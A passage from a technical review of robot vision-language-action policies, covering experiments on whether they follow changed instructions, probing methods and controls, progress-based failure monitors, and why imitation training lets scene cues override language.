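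For π0.5, a second experiment suggests that the instruction pulled the arm in the right direction, but too weakly. Fang and colleagues ran the same network with the instruction (giving actions a₁) and without it (a₀), and exaggerated the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀), with ω = 1.5.

Contact with the requested object rose from 30.8% to 40.5%, and completion of the requested task rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. If the words had changed the actions only at random, exaggerating that change should not have helped. The same procedure with ω = 3 barely helped OpenVLA-OFT, whose contact rate rose from 4.7% to 5.8%.

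The team also removed the original target from one set of scenes and kept the new instructions. Average contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The original target had evidently been attracting the arm. The gain doesn't prove that the policies then followed the instruction, since a policy that ignores language might also reach for whatever remains on the table.

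Hou and Zhao varied the requests more systematically. They added 59 tasks to the 40 original ones, each starting from the same state as an original task, and checked in the simulator that the robot could physically perform them. Over 20 trials per task, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. The result depended strongly on which part of the instruction had changed:

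- With a different object to pick up, it succeeded in 223 of 760 trials (29.3%), and in individual tasks from 0% to 80%.
- With a different place to put the object, it succeeded in none of 260.
- With a description picking out another bowl of the same kind, it succeeded in 11 of 100.
- With a request to open a drawer instead, it succeeded in 19 of 60.

Hou and Zhao seem to go too far in concluding from such results that policies like π0.5 largely ignore instructions. The Object suite has ten scenes, with ten original and 22 added tasks. By their own ceiling, a policy that ignores language could succeed in at most 10/32 of these tasks on average, or 31%, assuming it completes only one task per trial. π0.5 averages about 57%, based on its reported rates of 100% on the original tasks and 37.7% on the added ones. In the Spatial suite it averages about 30% against a ceiling of 26%, which is only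 slight evidence that language matters there.

### When the layout already predicts the task

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use cue conflicts to compare task suites in which the instruction matters to different degrees. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and another 5,400 with π0.5. For each swap, they kept the initial state but replaced the instruction with one for another task from the same suite that was valid in the scene. They then recorded which task's goal conditions the robot satisfied first. They also degraded the instructions in steps, down to random letters and an empty string.

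On Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 97% of instruction swaps. It also succeeded 97% of the time with paraphrases, 74% with only the content words, and 10% to 13% with random letters or no text. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy defaulted to a behaviour such as turning on the stove, which sometimes happened to be the requested task.

In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of items, so a policy can identify the task from the layout alone. When given swapped instructions there, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0% to 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%. A single policy trained on all four suites followed 98% of swapped instructions on Goal and none on Object, so the difference between the suites doesn't come from using separate networks. How much a policy relies on the instruction therefore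 depends on the scene, and a test in one kind of scene may be a poor predictor of behaviour in another.

π0.5 behaved the same way on Goal but not on Object, where it completed the requested task in 28% of swaps, the usual one in 30% and neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast to the training recipe, though the two policies also differ in architecture and pretraining. Estimates for π0.5 vary between studies, too. On requests for a different object, LIBERO-CF gives 5.8% success in its object suite, and LangGap gives 37.7% in the Object scenes. The studies chose different requests, and Xie and Alanwar used a different public fine-tune from Fang and colleagues, so none of these figures should be taken as the policy's general rate of obedience.

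Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, offer a measure of how far a training set makes language necessary. It is the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the initial scene S is known:

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

If every demonstration at the table takes the red cup, the value is 0 bits, and if half take the green one instead, it is 1 bit. The value for the four LIBERO suites together is 0.880 bits. Goal contributes about 0.83 of those bits (a quarter of log₂ 10), so in the other three suites the scene almost always determines the task. The value for RoboFollow's training set, in which up to 16 tasks share a scene, is 3.782 bits.

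A policy trained on more ambiguous scenes can still misinterpret new requests. After fine-tuning on RoboFollow, π0.5 chose the right target, motion or condition about 92% of the time on trained instructions, averaged over the four groups of scenes. In the same layouts, the average was about 38% for instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. When Guo and colleagues kept one group's instructions but swapped the objects' positions, π0 dropped from 98.2% to 0%. It had apparently learned to associate each instruction with a movement to a particular spot.

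This also explains how π0.5 can obey 97% of swaps on Goal but complete only 30% of the nine tasks that LangGap adds to the same scene. Xie and Alanwar used sentences that the policy had already seen in that scene, each with its own demonstrations. Those swaps show reliance on the instruction, but a policy can pass them by recognising ten whole sentences. Ji and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the two instructions in each pair share an identical starting state but only one comes with recorded actions.

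A visual cue that predicts the task does not necessarily become a scene proxy. Xie and Alanwar painted a small coloured square into every training image from Goal, with one colour for each task, and fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images. The policy still obeyed 92% of swapped instructions when the square indicated a different task from the instruction, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. They argue that the pretrained language pathway already fitted the demonstrations, so using the square would have done little to improve the fit. Their one attempt to produce the link between layout and disobedience experimentally therefore failed, and the evidence for that link remains a correlation across three suites.

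### Changing the picture instead

An experimenter can also keep the instruction and replace the image. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". They then compared its predicted movements under four kinds of visual input, with 100 cases each, while keeping the instruction and robot state the same. A movement counted as aligned if its endpoint lay on the instructed side of the starting point, so random directions would give an alignment rate of 0.50.

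| Image given with the instruction | Share of movements aligned | Cosine similarity to the demonstrated movement |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Another image from the same scene, not paired with the instruction | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 | 0.03 |

With the original image, the policy appeared to follow the instruction almost perfectly. With an unrelated image from the same scene, a third of its movements went the wrong way, even though the direction word had not changed. With the opposing image, alignment fell below chance.

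Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary VLA training grounds actions poorly in language, but the results don't show that the policy ignored the words. If the image alone had set the direction as reliably as the paired inputs did, only about 2% of movements should have matched the instruction in the last condition, instead of 35%. Language may explain part of that gap, and part may be noise caused by mismatched inputs unlike anything in training. The test also scores predicted movements, not completed tasks, so it complements the instruction swap but can't replace it.

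### Motor failure and disregard of the instruction

Real-robot trials by Fang and colleagues show both motor failure and disregard of the instruction. They gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative. With three identical cups on the table, the robot lifted the left one in 1 of 10 trials when asked to. In a scene with tape, mustard and a can of Pringles, it lifted the can in 2 of 10.

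The success rates are nearly equal, but the failures have different causes. When asked for the left cup, the robot went to the middle cup, the one from training, in eight trials and lifted it every time. When asked for the Pringles, it went for the can in eight trials and usually failed to pick it up. Better grasping would fix most of the Pringles failures but would not stop the robot from choosing the wrong cup.

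Poor execution is common enough to matter. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that VLAs facing unfamiliar inputs often showed sensible intentions but carried them out badly. Xie and Alanwar produced poor execution deliberately by adding severe blur and noise to the camera images, which cut completion of the requested task on Goal from 97% to 11% with the instruction intact.

The success rate of 0 out of 260 in LangGap therefore does not by itself show whether the arm carried the bowl to the old destination or headed for the new one and missed. Hou and Zhao write that the policy never redirects to another location, but they do not report where the arm went. Fine-tuning on 56 demonstrations of a single added task raised success from 3.75% to 90%, so the robot can learn such a movement, but the original policy may not have had the skill.

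Scoring approach or contact helps to settle such cases. Jiang and colleagues count committed approaches as well as completed tasks, and Guo and colleagues score the choice of target or action separately from its execution. For π0.5, Guo and colleagues' two scores average 55.7% and 53.0% over all their tests, so most of its errors there were in choosing what to do. Contact is an imperfect sign of intention, because a gripper can brush against one cup on its way to another. A contact score is most informative alongside the same score for the original object and a trial showing that the robot can handle the new object.

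### When the right response is to stop

After an instruction swap, the new task is feasible, and the policy should switch to it. If the requested object is missing, the policy should stop or report the problem. A mismatch head that checks scenes is directly relevant only when the object is missing.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should abstain, covers missing objects as well as ambiguous references, actions beyond the robot's abilities, and requests that are already satisfied. Tests of stopping also need feasible instructions, to detect systems that stop every time, as the first Leap-VLA gate did when it blocked every rollout. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that mixes new executable instructions with defective ones that the robot should reject.

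A robot that fails to complete an impossible task may still have attempted it rather than refused. *ConflictVLA-Bench* matches each false-premise run to a run that starts from the same state but has a valid instruction. To analyse failures, it keeps only pairs in which the robot succeeded with the valid instruction, which rules out a general lack of skill. It then measures how closely the arm approached the usual object, how similar its path was to its path in the valid run, and how much it reduced its movements.

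OpenVLA completed the original task in 78.7% of the valid runs but only 22.5% of the runs with a false premise. When the premise was false, it often seems to have started the familiar task and then failed, rather than responding sensibly to the bad instruction. In the qualifying failures, its approach towards the usual object was on average 69% as large as in the matching valid run, and the size of its actions fell by only 37%. π0.5 completed the original task in 77.2% of the runs with a false premise.

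Telling the policies to check the premise first did not reliably help. Such a prompt made π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens, complete the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the premise was false. But it also lowered success with valid instructions by 38.8 points, so it had mostly made the policy worse at carrying out tasks.

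## Policies whose instructions can be decoded but are not followed

When a policy repeats its familiar task after its instruction is changed, it may have lost the new instruction, or its activations may still contain the instruction while something else determines what the arm does. Researchers use probes to distinguish these cases. Experiments in 2026 found policies in which probes could identify the requested object from the activations almost perfectly, even though the arm went to a different object. The strength of this evidence depends on where in the network the probe reads, because some probes would succeed on any network that doesn't erase its input.

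### Fitting a probe and choosing a baseline

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a policy's activations identify the requested object. She runs the frozen policy on N inputs, records a vector of D activations from one layer each time, and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix X. A second matrix Y has one column per object, with a 1 where that object was the requested one and a 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression then finds the weights W and offsets b that minimise

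‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + α‖W‖²,

where 1 is a column of ones and α sets the penalty on large weights. For a new vector x, the probe's answer is the object with the highest score in xᵀW + bᵀ. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of probe in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

A linear probe's high accuracy on its training examples means little. Each vector from the language model inside π0.5 has 2,048 entries, and when there are fewer examples than entries, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The probe therefore has to be tested on separate examples that differ enough from the training examples. Successive frames of one recording are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. *PAIR* (2026), which probed 500 frames from LIBERO's Spatial suite, kept all frames of a recording in the same set. To claim that a probe works in new scenes,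 a researcher has to hold out whole scenes.

The accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In the simulated test by Jiang and colleagues, each of ten objects is the target in six of ten scenes, so guessing at random among all ten is right 10% of the time. Each scene contains only six of the objects, so a classifier that recognises the scene and guesses among the objects in it is right 17% of the time. A classifier given only the sentence is right every time, because the sentence names the object.

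Probes for the task as a whole need the same care. *PAIR* tested whether activations identify which of the ten tasks in the Spatial suite the robot is performing. The scene almost always determines the task in that suite, so a probe could score well without any information from the instruction.

### Controls, and what they leave open

A flexible probe can learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

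selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, accuracy was higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

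*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives the same formula. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the formula's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its prompting-based method reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the method was highly selective. Each random tag is still determined by the word, which the activations encode.

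Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied language models in which success depended partly on how far along a chain of reasoning a state was taken. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that only recognises position gains no advantage. The equivalent for a robot policy would be to shuffle labels within each scene.

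Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on tasks that required a property, such as verb tense or the subject's number, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, even when the models had learned their word embeddings from scratch. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed this and other limitations of the method. A policy trained at the table where every demonstration takes the red cup could likewise encode "green" even though its training never required it.

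### Four policies that kept to the original target

Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two WAMs, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. In GR00T N1.7, a vision-language module feeds a separate action generator. LingBot-VA generates future frames and actions together. The ten simulated scenes came from LIBERO's Object suite. Each contains its original target and five alternatives, which gives 60 pairs of scene and target. The alternatives were all visible, within reach and present in the training data. The team built six physical scenes in the same way, for another 36 pairs.

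The researchers replaced the target's name and left the rest of the instruction and the scene unchanged. They counted an approach when the arm clearly moved toward an object or attempted to manipulate it. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Setting and policy | Approaches requested object | Completes requested task | Approaches original object | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
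| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Poor grasping cannot explain these results. In simulation, π0.5 rarely approached the requested object, but when it did, it usually completed the requested task. The two WAMs did no better than the VLAs, so learning to predict video was not enough to make them follow the instruction.

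Language still affected the policies' behaviour, however. When the team replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal. Another condition, which replaced object names with random nouns, is harder to interpret. π0.5's success on Object fell by only 1.6 points, but this may not mean that the target's name had little effect, because the program replaced only names on a list of 45 words. The list includes "butter", "sauce" and "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "juice". If the program worked as the appendix describes, half of the ten Object instructions kept the target's name and lost only the word "basket".

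### Reading actions from intermediate layers

To see how far a changed instruction affects the computation of actions, Jiang and colleagues applied each policy's own action output to the activations of earlier layers. At layer l and denoising step s, this produces a provisional action chunk â. They compared the chunk under a changed instruction q with the one under the original instruction:

D(q) = (1/HC) Σ (â_q − â_orig)²,

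where the sum runs over the H time steps of the chunk and the C = 7 coordinates of each action. The camera images, the robot's state and the initial noise were the same for both instructions. The robot never executed the alternative actions.

In all four models, names of objects outside the scene changed the provisional actions least. Names of other objects in the scene changed them more, and random sentences changed them most. These changes generally grew over the denoising steps. Some of that growth may be accumulation, since each step starts from the previous step's result, which already differs between the two runs.

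This is evidence that the words affect the actions, but D does not measure whether an action moves towards the requested object. Squaring removes the sign, so a one-centimetre shift towards the milk counts the same as one away from it. Random sentences produced the largest values without naming a sensible target. The analysis also covers only one successful rollout per model.

### The object's name is already in the input

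Jiang and colleagues then fitted target probes to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using the average activation of the instruction tokens at each layer as input. Accuracy was essentially perfect for both models before and after fine-tuning, both in simulation and on the real robot.

These numbers look like striking evidence that the policies encode a request and then disregard it. But the test is very easy. Every instruction in it asks the robot to pick up some object and place it in the basket, and only the object's name varies. Let c be the sum of the input vectors for the shared words, nⱼ the sum for the name of object j, and Tⱼ the number of tokens. Leaving aside any information about word order, the average at the network's input is

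(c + nⱼ)/Tⱼ.

Ten objects give ten points in a space with about two thousand dimensions, and a linear probe can easily separate them. A held-out example has the same sentence as several training examples from other scenes, so its vector is identical to theirs before the network has processed anything, and the probe can already reach 100% accuracy.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. The name therefore stays readable as later layers mix in other information, unless some layer cancels it. High decoding accuracy at a late layer may show little more than that no layer cancelled the name.

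The target probe also has the same structure as a control task, because its labels are an arbitrary numbering of the ten objects and the object's name alone determines each label. Randomly renumbering the objects would give an equally easy control task, so selectivity would be close to zero. This would show that the probe's answers, even when correct, depend on the identity of a word and not on anything the policy has computed about the scene.

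The paper concludes only that the result rules out a complete loss of the target's identity from these activations. The appendix adds that the result doesn't establish that the models causally use this information or correctly link the word to the object in the image. The models passed the test equally well before fine-tuning, so passing it doesn't show that they learned anything from the robot tasks.

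The companion probe, which identifies the scene from the same averaged instruction tokens, was also close to perfect. This result is more informative because the same sentence occurs in several scenes, so the scene cannot be identified from the words alone. The scene information must have reached the instruction tokens through attention to the images or the robot's state.

### More scene in the instruction tokens

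Jiang and colleagues next examined how fine-tuning rearranged these tokens. They used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points on a plane and keeps neighbours together where possible. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's averaged instructions clustered by target in every layer shown. After fine-tuning, they still clustered by target in layer 1, but mainly by scene in layers 6 and 13. In layer 18 the points were more scattered, with some grouping by target.

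Such a drawing can mislead, so the team added a numerical analysis. It described each averaged instruction as a mixture of 12 components, using the same components before and after fine-tuning. For each component, regressions then measured how much of its variance the scene label explained (R²_S), how much the target label explained (R²_T), and how much both explained together (R²_ST). The part that only one label can explain is

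U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T and U_target = R²_ST − R²_S.

For example, if the scene alone explains 60% of the variance, the target alone 25%, and both together 80%, then U_scene is 55% and U_target is 20%. In the simulated scenes, fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target for all 12 components at every analysed layer from layer 2 onwards.

The target probe could stay near 100% throughout, because a probe needs only a direction along which the targets differ, however slightly. Suppose that changing the scene moves the activations by 10 units, and changing the target moves them by 0.1 units in another direction. The target then accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the variance, but a probe can compensate by giving that direction a large weight. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the action output gives that direction any weight.

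The team also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action expert's input. For each token, they added up the vectors that attention passes on from it, over all layers and heads, and divided the length of the sum by the total for all tokens. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot, and about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0.

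These shares are a poor guide to how much the instruction matters. π0.5's share varied by only about two points on LIBERO, even though a random sentence reduced its success far more on Goal than on Object. On RoboTwin 2.0, where the share was under 2%, a random sentence still cut success from 72.8% to 48.9%. A short vector can change the outcome if the action expert responds strongly to its direction.

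In another example, the request changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention of the target's own tokens stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped. Jiang and colleagues state that none of these analyses of attention and geometry establishes a cause. The scene's larger role after fine-tuning accompanies the failure to follow instructions, but it might be the reason for the failure, a by-product of it, or unrelated to how the policy selects its target.

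### Asking the image which object is requested

A harder test is to decode from the image tokens whether each patch belongs to the requested object. Ji and colleagues built such a test with 515 instructions in 256 simulated scenes. They assigned each patch to the object that covers most of it. When the instruction changes, the image stays the same but the correct labels switch. For example, a patch showing the green cup is a target if the user asks for green and a non-target if the user asks for red.

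Neither the picture nor the word alone is enough to do better than 50%, as with a mismatch head tested on every combination of scene and instruction. A linear probe cannot do the matching itself, because it can only add a score for the cup's appearance to a score for the requested colour. It can succeed only if an earlier part of the network has already marked the patch as belonging to the requested object. A flexible probe could compare appearance and colour on its own, so its success would show only that both were available. The probe's capacity therefore matters even more here than in part-of-speech tagging.

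On this test, a WAM that rarely followed new instructions averaged 51.5%, while a version trained to follow them averaged 77.5%. The near-ceiling results for instruction tokens and the near-chance result for image tokens come from different models, but they are compatible, because a network can retain the word "milk" perfectly in its instruction tokens without marking the milk in its image tokens.

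A network may find the requested object even when its image tokens score low, because it may encode the match in a nonlinear form or in other tokens. Keller and colleagues found that a mismatched instruction left a much clearer trace in SmolVLA's robot-state token than in the camera tokens of the same layer. Scores also depend on depth. When *PAIR* tried to read the recorded action chunk from a baseline policy's action tokens, the fit improved from block to block and peaked at the last one (R² = 0.844).

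### Progress on the wrong fruit

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed for a quantity that the instruction does not name. They defined it as the share of the recording that remains,

τ = 1 − t/T,

where t is the current time step and T is the last one, so τ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on ten simulated tasks with 500 demonstrations each. A linear probe on the first layer of its language model predicted τ with an R² of 0.95 on held-out recordings.

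In the study's first control, even large nonlinear probes did far worse on shuffled labels than on real ones, so memorisation does not explain the result. In the second, a linear probe fitted to the raw observations failed completely on new episodes of one task, while a probe on the activations reached an average R² of 0.807. The network computes its activations from those same observations, so it put information they already contained into a form that a linear probe can read.

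Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays correct when the inputs that determine the property change. They tested for strong decodability by changing one noun in the instruction, such as "pear" to "apple", while feeding in the same recorded images. The arm in the recording still heads for the pear, so it makes no progress on the new request, and τ should stay at about 1. The first-layer probe's output barely changed, because it was tracking the arm's progress on the recorded task regardless of the instruction.

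The team then fitted a new linear probe at layer 10, using activations for swapped instructions labelled τ = 1. This probe did respond to the noun, with output that stayed near 1 after a swap and fell normally under the original instruction, but its R² was only 0.33. When the team repeated the procedure at every layer, layers 0 to 4 showed almost no sensitivity to the noun. Sensitivity appeared around layers 5 and 6, held steady through the middle and later layers, and declined at the last one. The first layer, where progress is easiest to read, is therefore the worst layer for checking whether that progress matches the request.

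The layer-10 probe gives every swapped instruction the same label, so it is close to a mismatch head fitted to frozen activations. It is also weaker evidence than the term "strong decodability" suggests, because the definition rules out retraining and this probe was trained on swaps.

On one of the ten tasks, placing a named fruit on a plate, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these readings with what the policy did. When they changed the instruction to name another fruit in the scene, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the target and another object, the arm grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes and went to its old location in the rest. The second result shows that the policy relied mostly on location rather than on the fruit's identity.

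The samples are small, so ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a policy that follows the new noun up to about a quarter of the time. The count of 3 in 18 is a lower bound on how often the policy chose the right fruit, because the score gives no credit for reaching that fruit but failing to grasp it. Still, the arm did not respond to the change of noun in any trial here, even though the policy's activations distinguished a matching noun from a non-matching one.

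The team also tried to steer the policy by shifting the first-layer activations along the probe's direction. Probe outputs in later layers did not change, and the actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. The team calls this a narrow test because it covered only one direction, one layer and one size of shift.

The progress signal can still help detect failures. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it to build a monitor that raises an alarm when decoded progress lags behind the average successful run. On 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures, the monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.909, close to the 0.930 of a detector trained on labelled failures. On six real tasks, it ranged from 0.26, for pouring coffee beans, to 0.92. A similar probe on PaliGemma, π0.5's base vision-language model, also detected simulated failures well (0.88,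 against 0.93 for π0.5 in that comparison), although PaliGemma had never controlled a robot. The study did not test swapped instructions. If its probe also ignores the noun, an arm that smoothly delivers the wrong fruit would appear to be making normal progress.

### A correct answer and a wrong movement

Researchers can also read a vision-language backbone without fitting a classifier, by asking it what an instruction means. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, did this for three WAMs and compared the answers with the policies' behaviour. They gave each policy the same spatial goals in different words, from identical starting states. For example, one wording asked the robot to move the mustard so that the mustard was to the right of a raisin box, and another asked it to move the mustard so that the box was to the left of the mustard. Over 864 rollouts, policies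 reached the required arrangement 12.2 percentage points less often on average when the description started with the object that was not to be moved, as in the second wording.

The clearest case is Cosmos3 Nano, a policy from NVIDIA. It put the mustard bottle in the right place in 8 of 8 runs with the mustard-first wording, but in none of 8 with the box-first wording. In a separate test, a language model with the same weights as the policy's language component had to name the object to move, the reference object and the required relation. It answered correctly for all 30 instructions from text alone. Adding camera images caused a few errors, but none involved the mustard. The language model therefore identified the mustard goal correctly even with the wording on which the policy failed.

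A second policy, FLUX 3 Action, fell from 8 of 8 successes to 2 of 8 on the same goal, but its text encoder also got the box-first sentence wrong, giving "left" instead of "right". Here that error could explain the behaviour, though the study doesn't show that it did.

Scores for the final arrangement can also make a policy look more obedient than it was. For the goal of placing a cube behind a bowl, Nano scored 0 of 8 with the cube-first wording and 7 of 8 with the bowl-first wording. In the rollout the team examined, the robot moved the bowl and left the cube where it was.

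Each of these counts is based on eight starting states, and the language tests were exploratory. Abbas and colleagues caution that the answers do not show how the policy represents the goal internally. A direct question may also cause the language model to compute a relation that the same weights do not compute when they only supply features for the robot's actions.

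## Why accurate detection and scene-driven action can coexist

A policy can encode its instruction correctly and still act on the scene, because imitation learning may not penalise it for ignoring the instruction. If the robot picks up the red cup in every demonstration at a table, a policy can reproduce the recorded actions by following either the instruction or the scene. Unlike the action output, a mismatch head trained on shuffled instruction-scene pairs must compare the two to succeed.

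### What the imitation loss can distinguish

Let O be the observation, L the instruction and A the demonstrated action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the observation is known, is the conditional mutual information

I(A; L | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, L),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. At this table the value is 0, because the picture already determines which cup the operator takes. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, the lowest possible average loss is H(A | O, L) with the instruction and H(A | O) without it, so here the two are equal. The same holds for flow matching. The best possible output there is the average of ε − a over all demonstrations consistent with the noisy mixture, the observation and the instruction. If p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o), that average is the same with or without the instruction.

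The equality covers only pairs that occur in the data. Nobody asks for the green cup at this table during training, so the loss does not directly constrain what the policy does when a user later asks for it.

Real datasets are rarely this strict. *APT* gives a bound for the general case:

0 ≤ H(A | O) − H(A | O, L) ≤ H(L | O).

Given the observation O, the instruction L can add no more information about the action than the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, H(L | O). If one demonstration in 100 at this table takes the green cup, H(L | O) is about 0.08 bits in the opening frame, so ignoring the language there increases average loss by at most 0.08 bits.

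The bound applies to every frame of a recording, and in most frames the arm is already moving. Even if the robot takes the green cup in half the demonstrations, the camera soon shows which cup the gripper is approaching, and from then on the instruction adds little information. A dataset can therefore have a full bit of ambiguity in its opening frames but much less on average. When the robot is deployed, though, its first movements largely decide which cup it takes.

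Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made an earlier version of this argument in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. A recording of T frames contains T images and T actions but only one instruction, and they argued that this imbalance pushes training towards visual shortcuts. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because recordings in LIBERO's Goal suite also have one instruction each, yet Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT followed 97% of instruction swaps there. Goal stands out because its ten tasks share a scene.

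The bound also doesn't show that training will produce a scene-driven policy. *APT* adds that gradient descent favours the vision-only solution because it is simpler. This is plausible, but it depends on what the network can already do when training starts. *LangForce* makes the stronger claim that vanishing mutual information prevents the model from learning any extra dependence on language. That is too strong, because a loss that doesn't reward using the instruction doesn't penalise it either.

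### Policies trained without instructions

Pilot experiments in *LangForce* show that some benchmarks barely require language. The paper compares a VLA built on the Qwen3-VL vision-language model and trained with the instruction masked to the same architecture trained normally. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
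| RoboCasa, 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

The result on Goal is almost exactly the 10% expected of a policy without language when ten tasks share a scene. The tasks behind the RoboCasa average show a similar contrast. The vision-only policy did slightly better than the normal one on tasks that involve putting something into a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closing it (54.0% against 50.3%), but much worse on tasks that involve moving an object from a plate to another container (42.0% against 58.5%).

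In a third pilot, on two large collections of real robot recordings, the vision-only model reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. The vision-only loss is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help, although *LangForce* calls the two losses comparable. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training recordings, the vision-only model almost never succeeded, while the full model averaged 55.2% success.

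These pilots show where language was unnecessary, not that the normally trained models ignored it. On Goal, the normal model must have used it.

*LangForce* explains the shortcut with Bayes' rule:

π(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o) · p(ℓ | a, o) / p(ℓ | o).

The factor p(a | o) describes what people usually do in this scene, and the ratio corrects it for the instruction. If the instruction can already be predicted from the scene, seeing the action makes it no more predictable. The ratio is then close to 1, which leaves only the usual behaviour for the scene. Xu and colleagues had used the same factorisation to train in two stages, first learning actions from images and then fitting the language part.

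*LangForce* aims to increase that ratio within a single training run. It adds 64 learnable tokens, called latent action queries, and passes only their activations to the action expert. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so queries placed before the instruction contain only visual information, while queries placed after it can contain both. Training uses both orders, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on their action losses. Another term, with weight 0.1, rewards queries that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. At run time, the queries always follow the instruction.

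Success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with 2.3 points of the gain coming from the queries alone, and success on RoboCasa rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. It is less clear that the Bayesian account explains these gains. The extra term, as the paper describes it, uses the queries placed before the instruction. Their activations are computed from the image alone, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term may make the image's information about the instruction easier to use, but it cannot measure what the action adds to that information.

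The paper also reports that Goal instructions are harder to predict from images for its model than for the baseline (9.47 against 8.51 nats per token), and interprets this as preserved uncertainty about the task. But with ten equally likely instructions, the uncertainty over the whole sentence is only log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Both figures are so far above this that they probably measure how badly the fine-tuned models predict text.

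Stronger dependence on language may also make a policy less reliable when objects move. *APT* compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named a different object in the Spatial scenes, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. When the instruction stayed the same but the objects had moved, LangForce did worse than π0.5, with 11% against 20% on Spatial and 4% against 38% on Goal. *APT* suggests that forcing actions to depend on language suppressed visual cues that the policy needed. The two systems also differ in backbone and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the LangForce objective.

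### A toy model with three features

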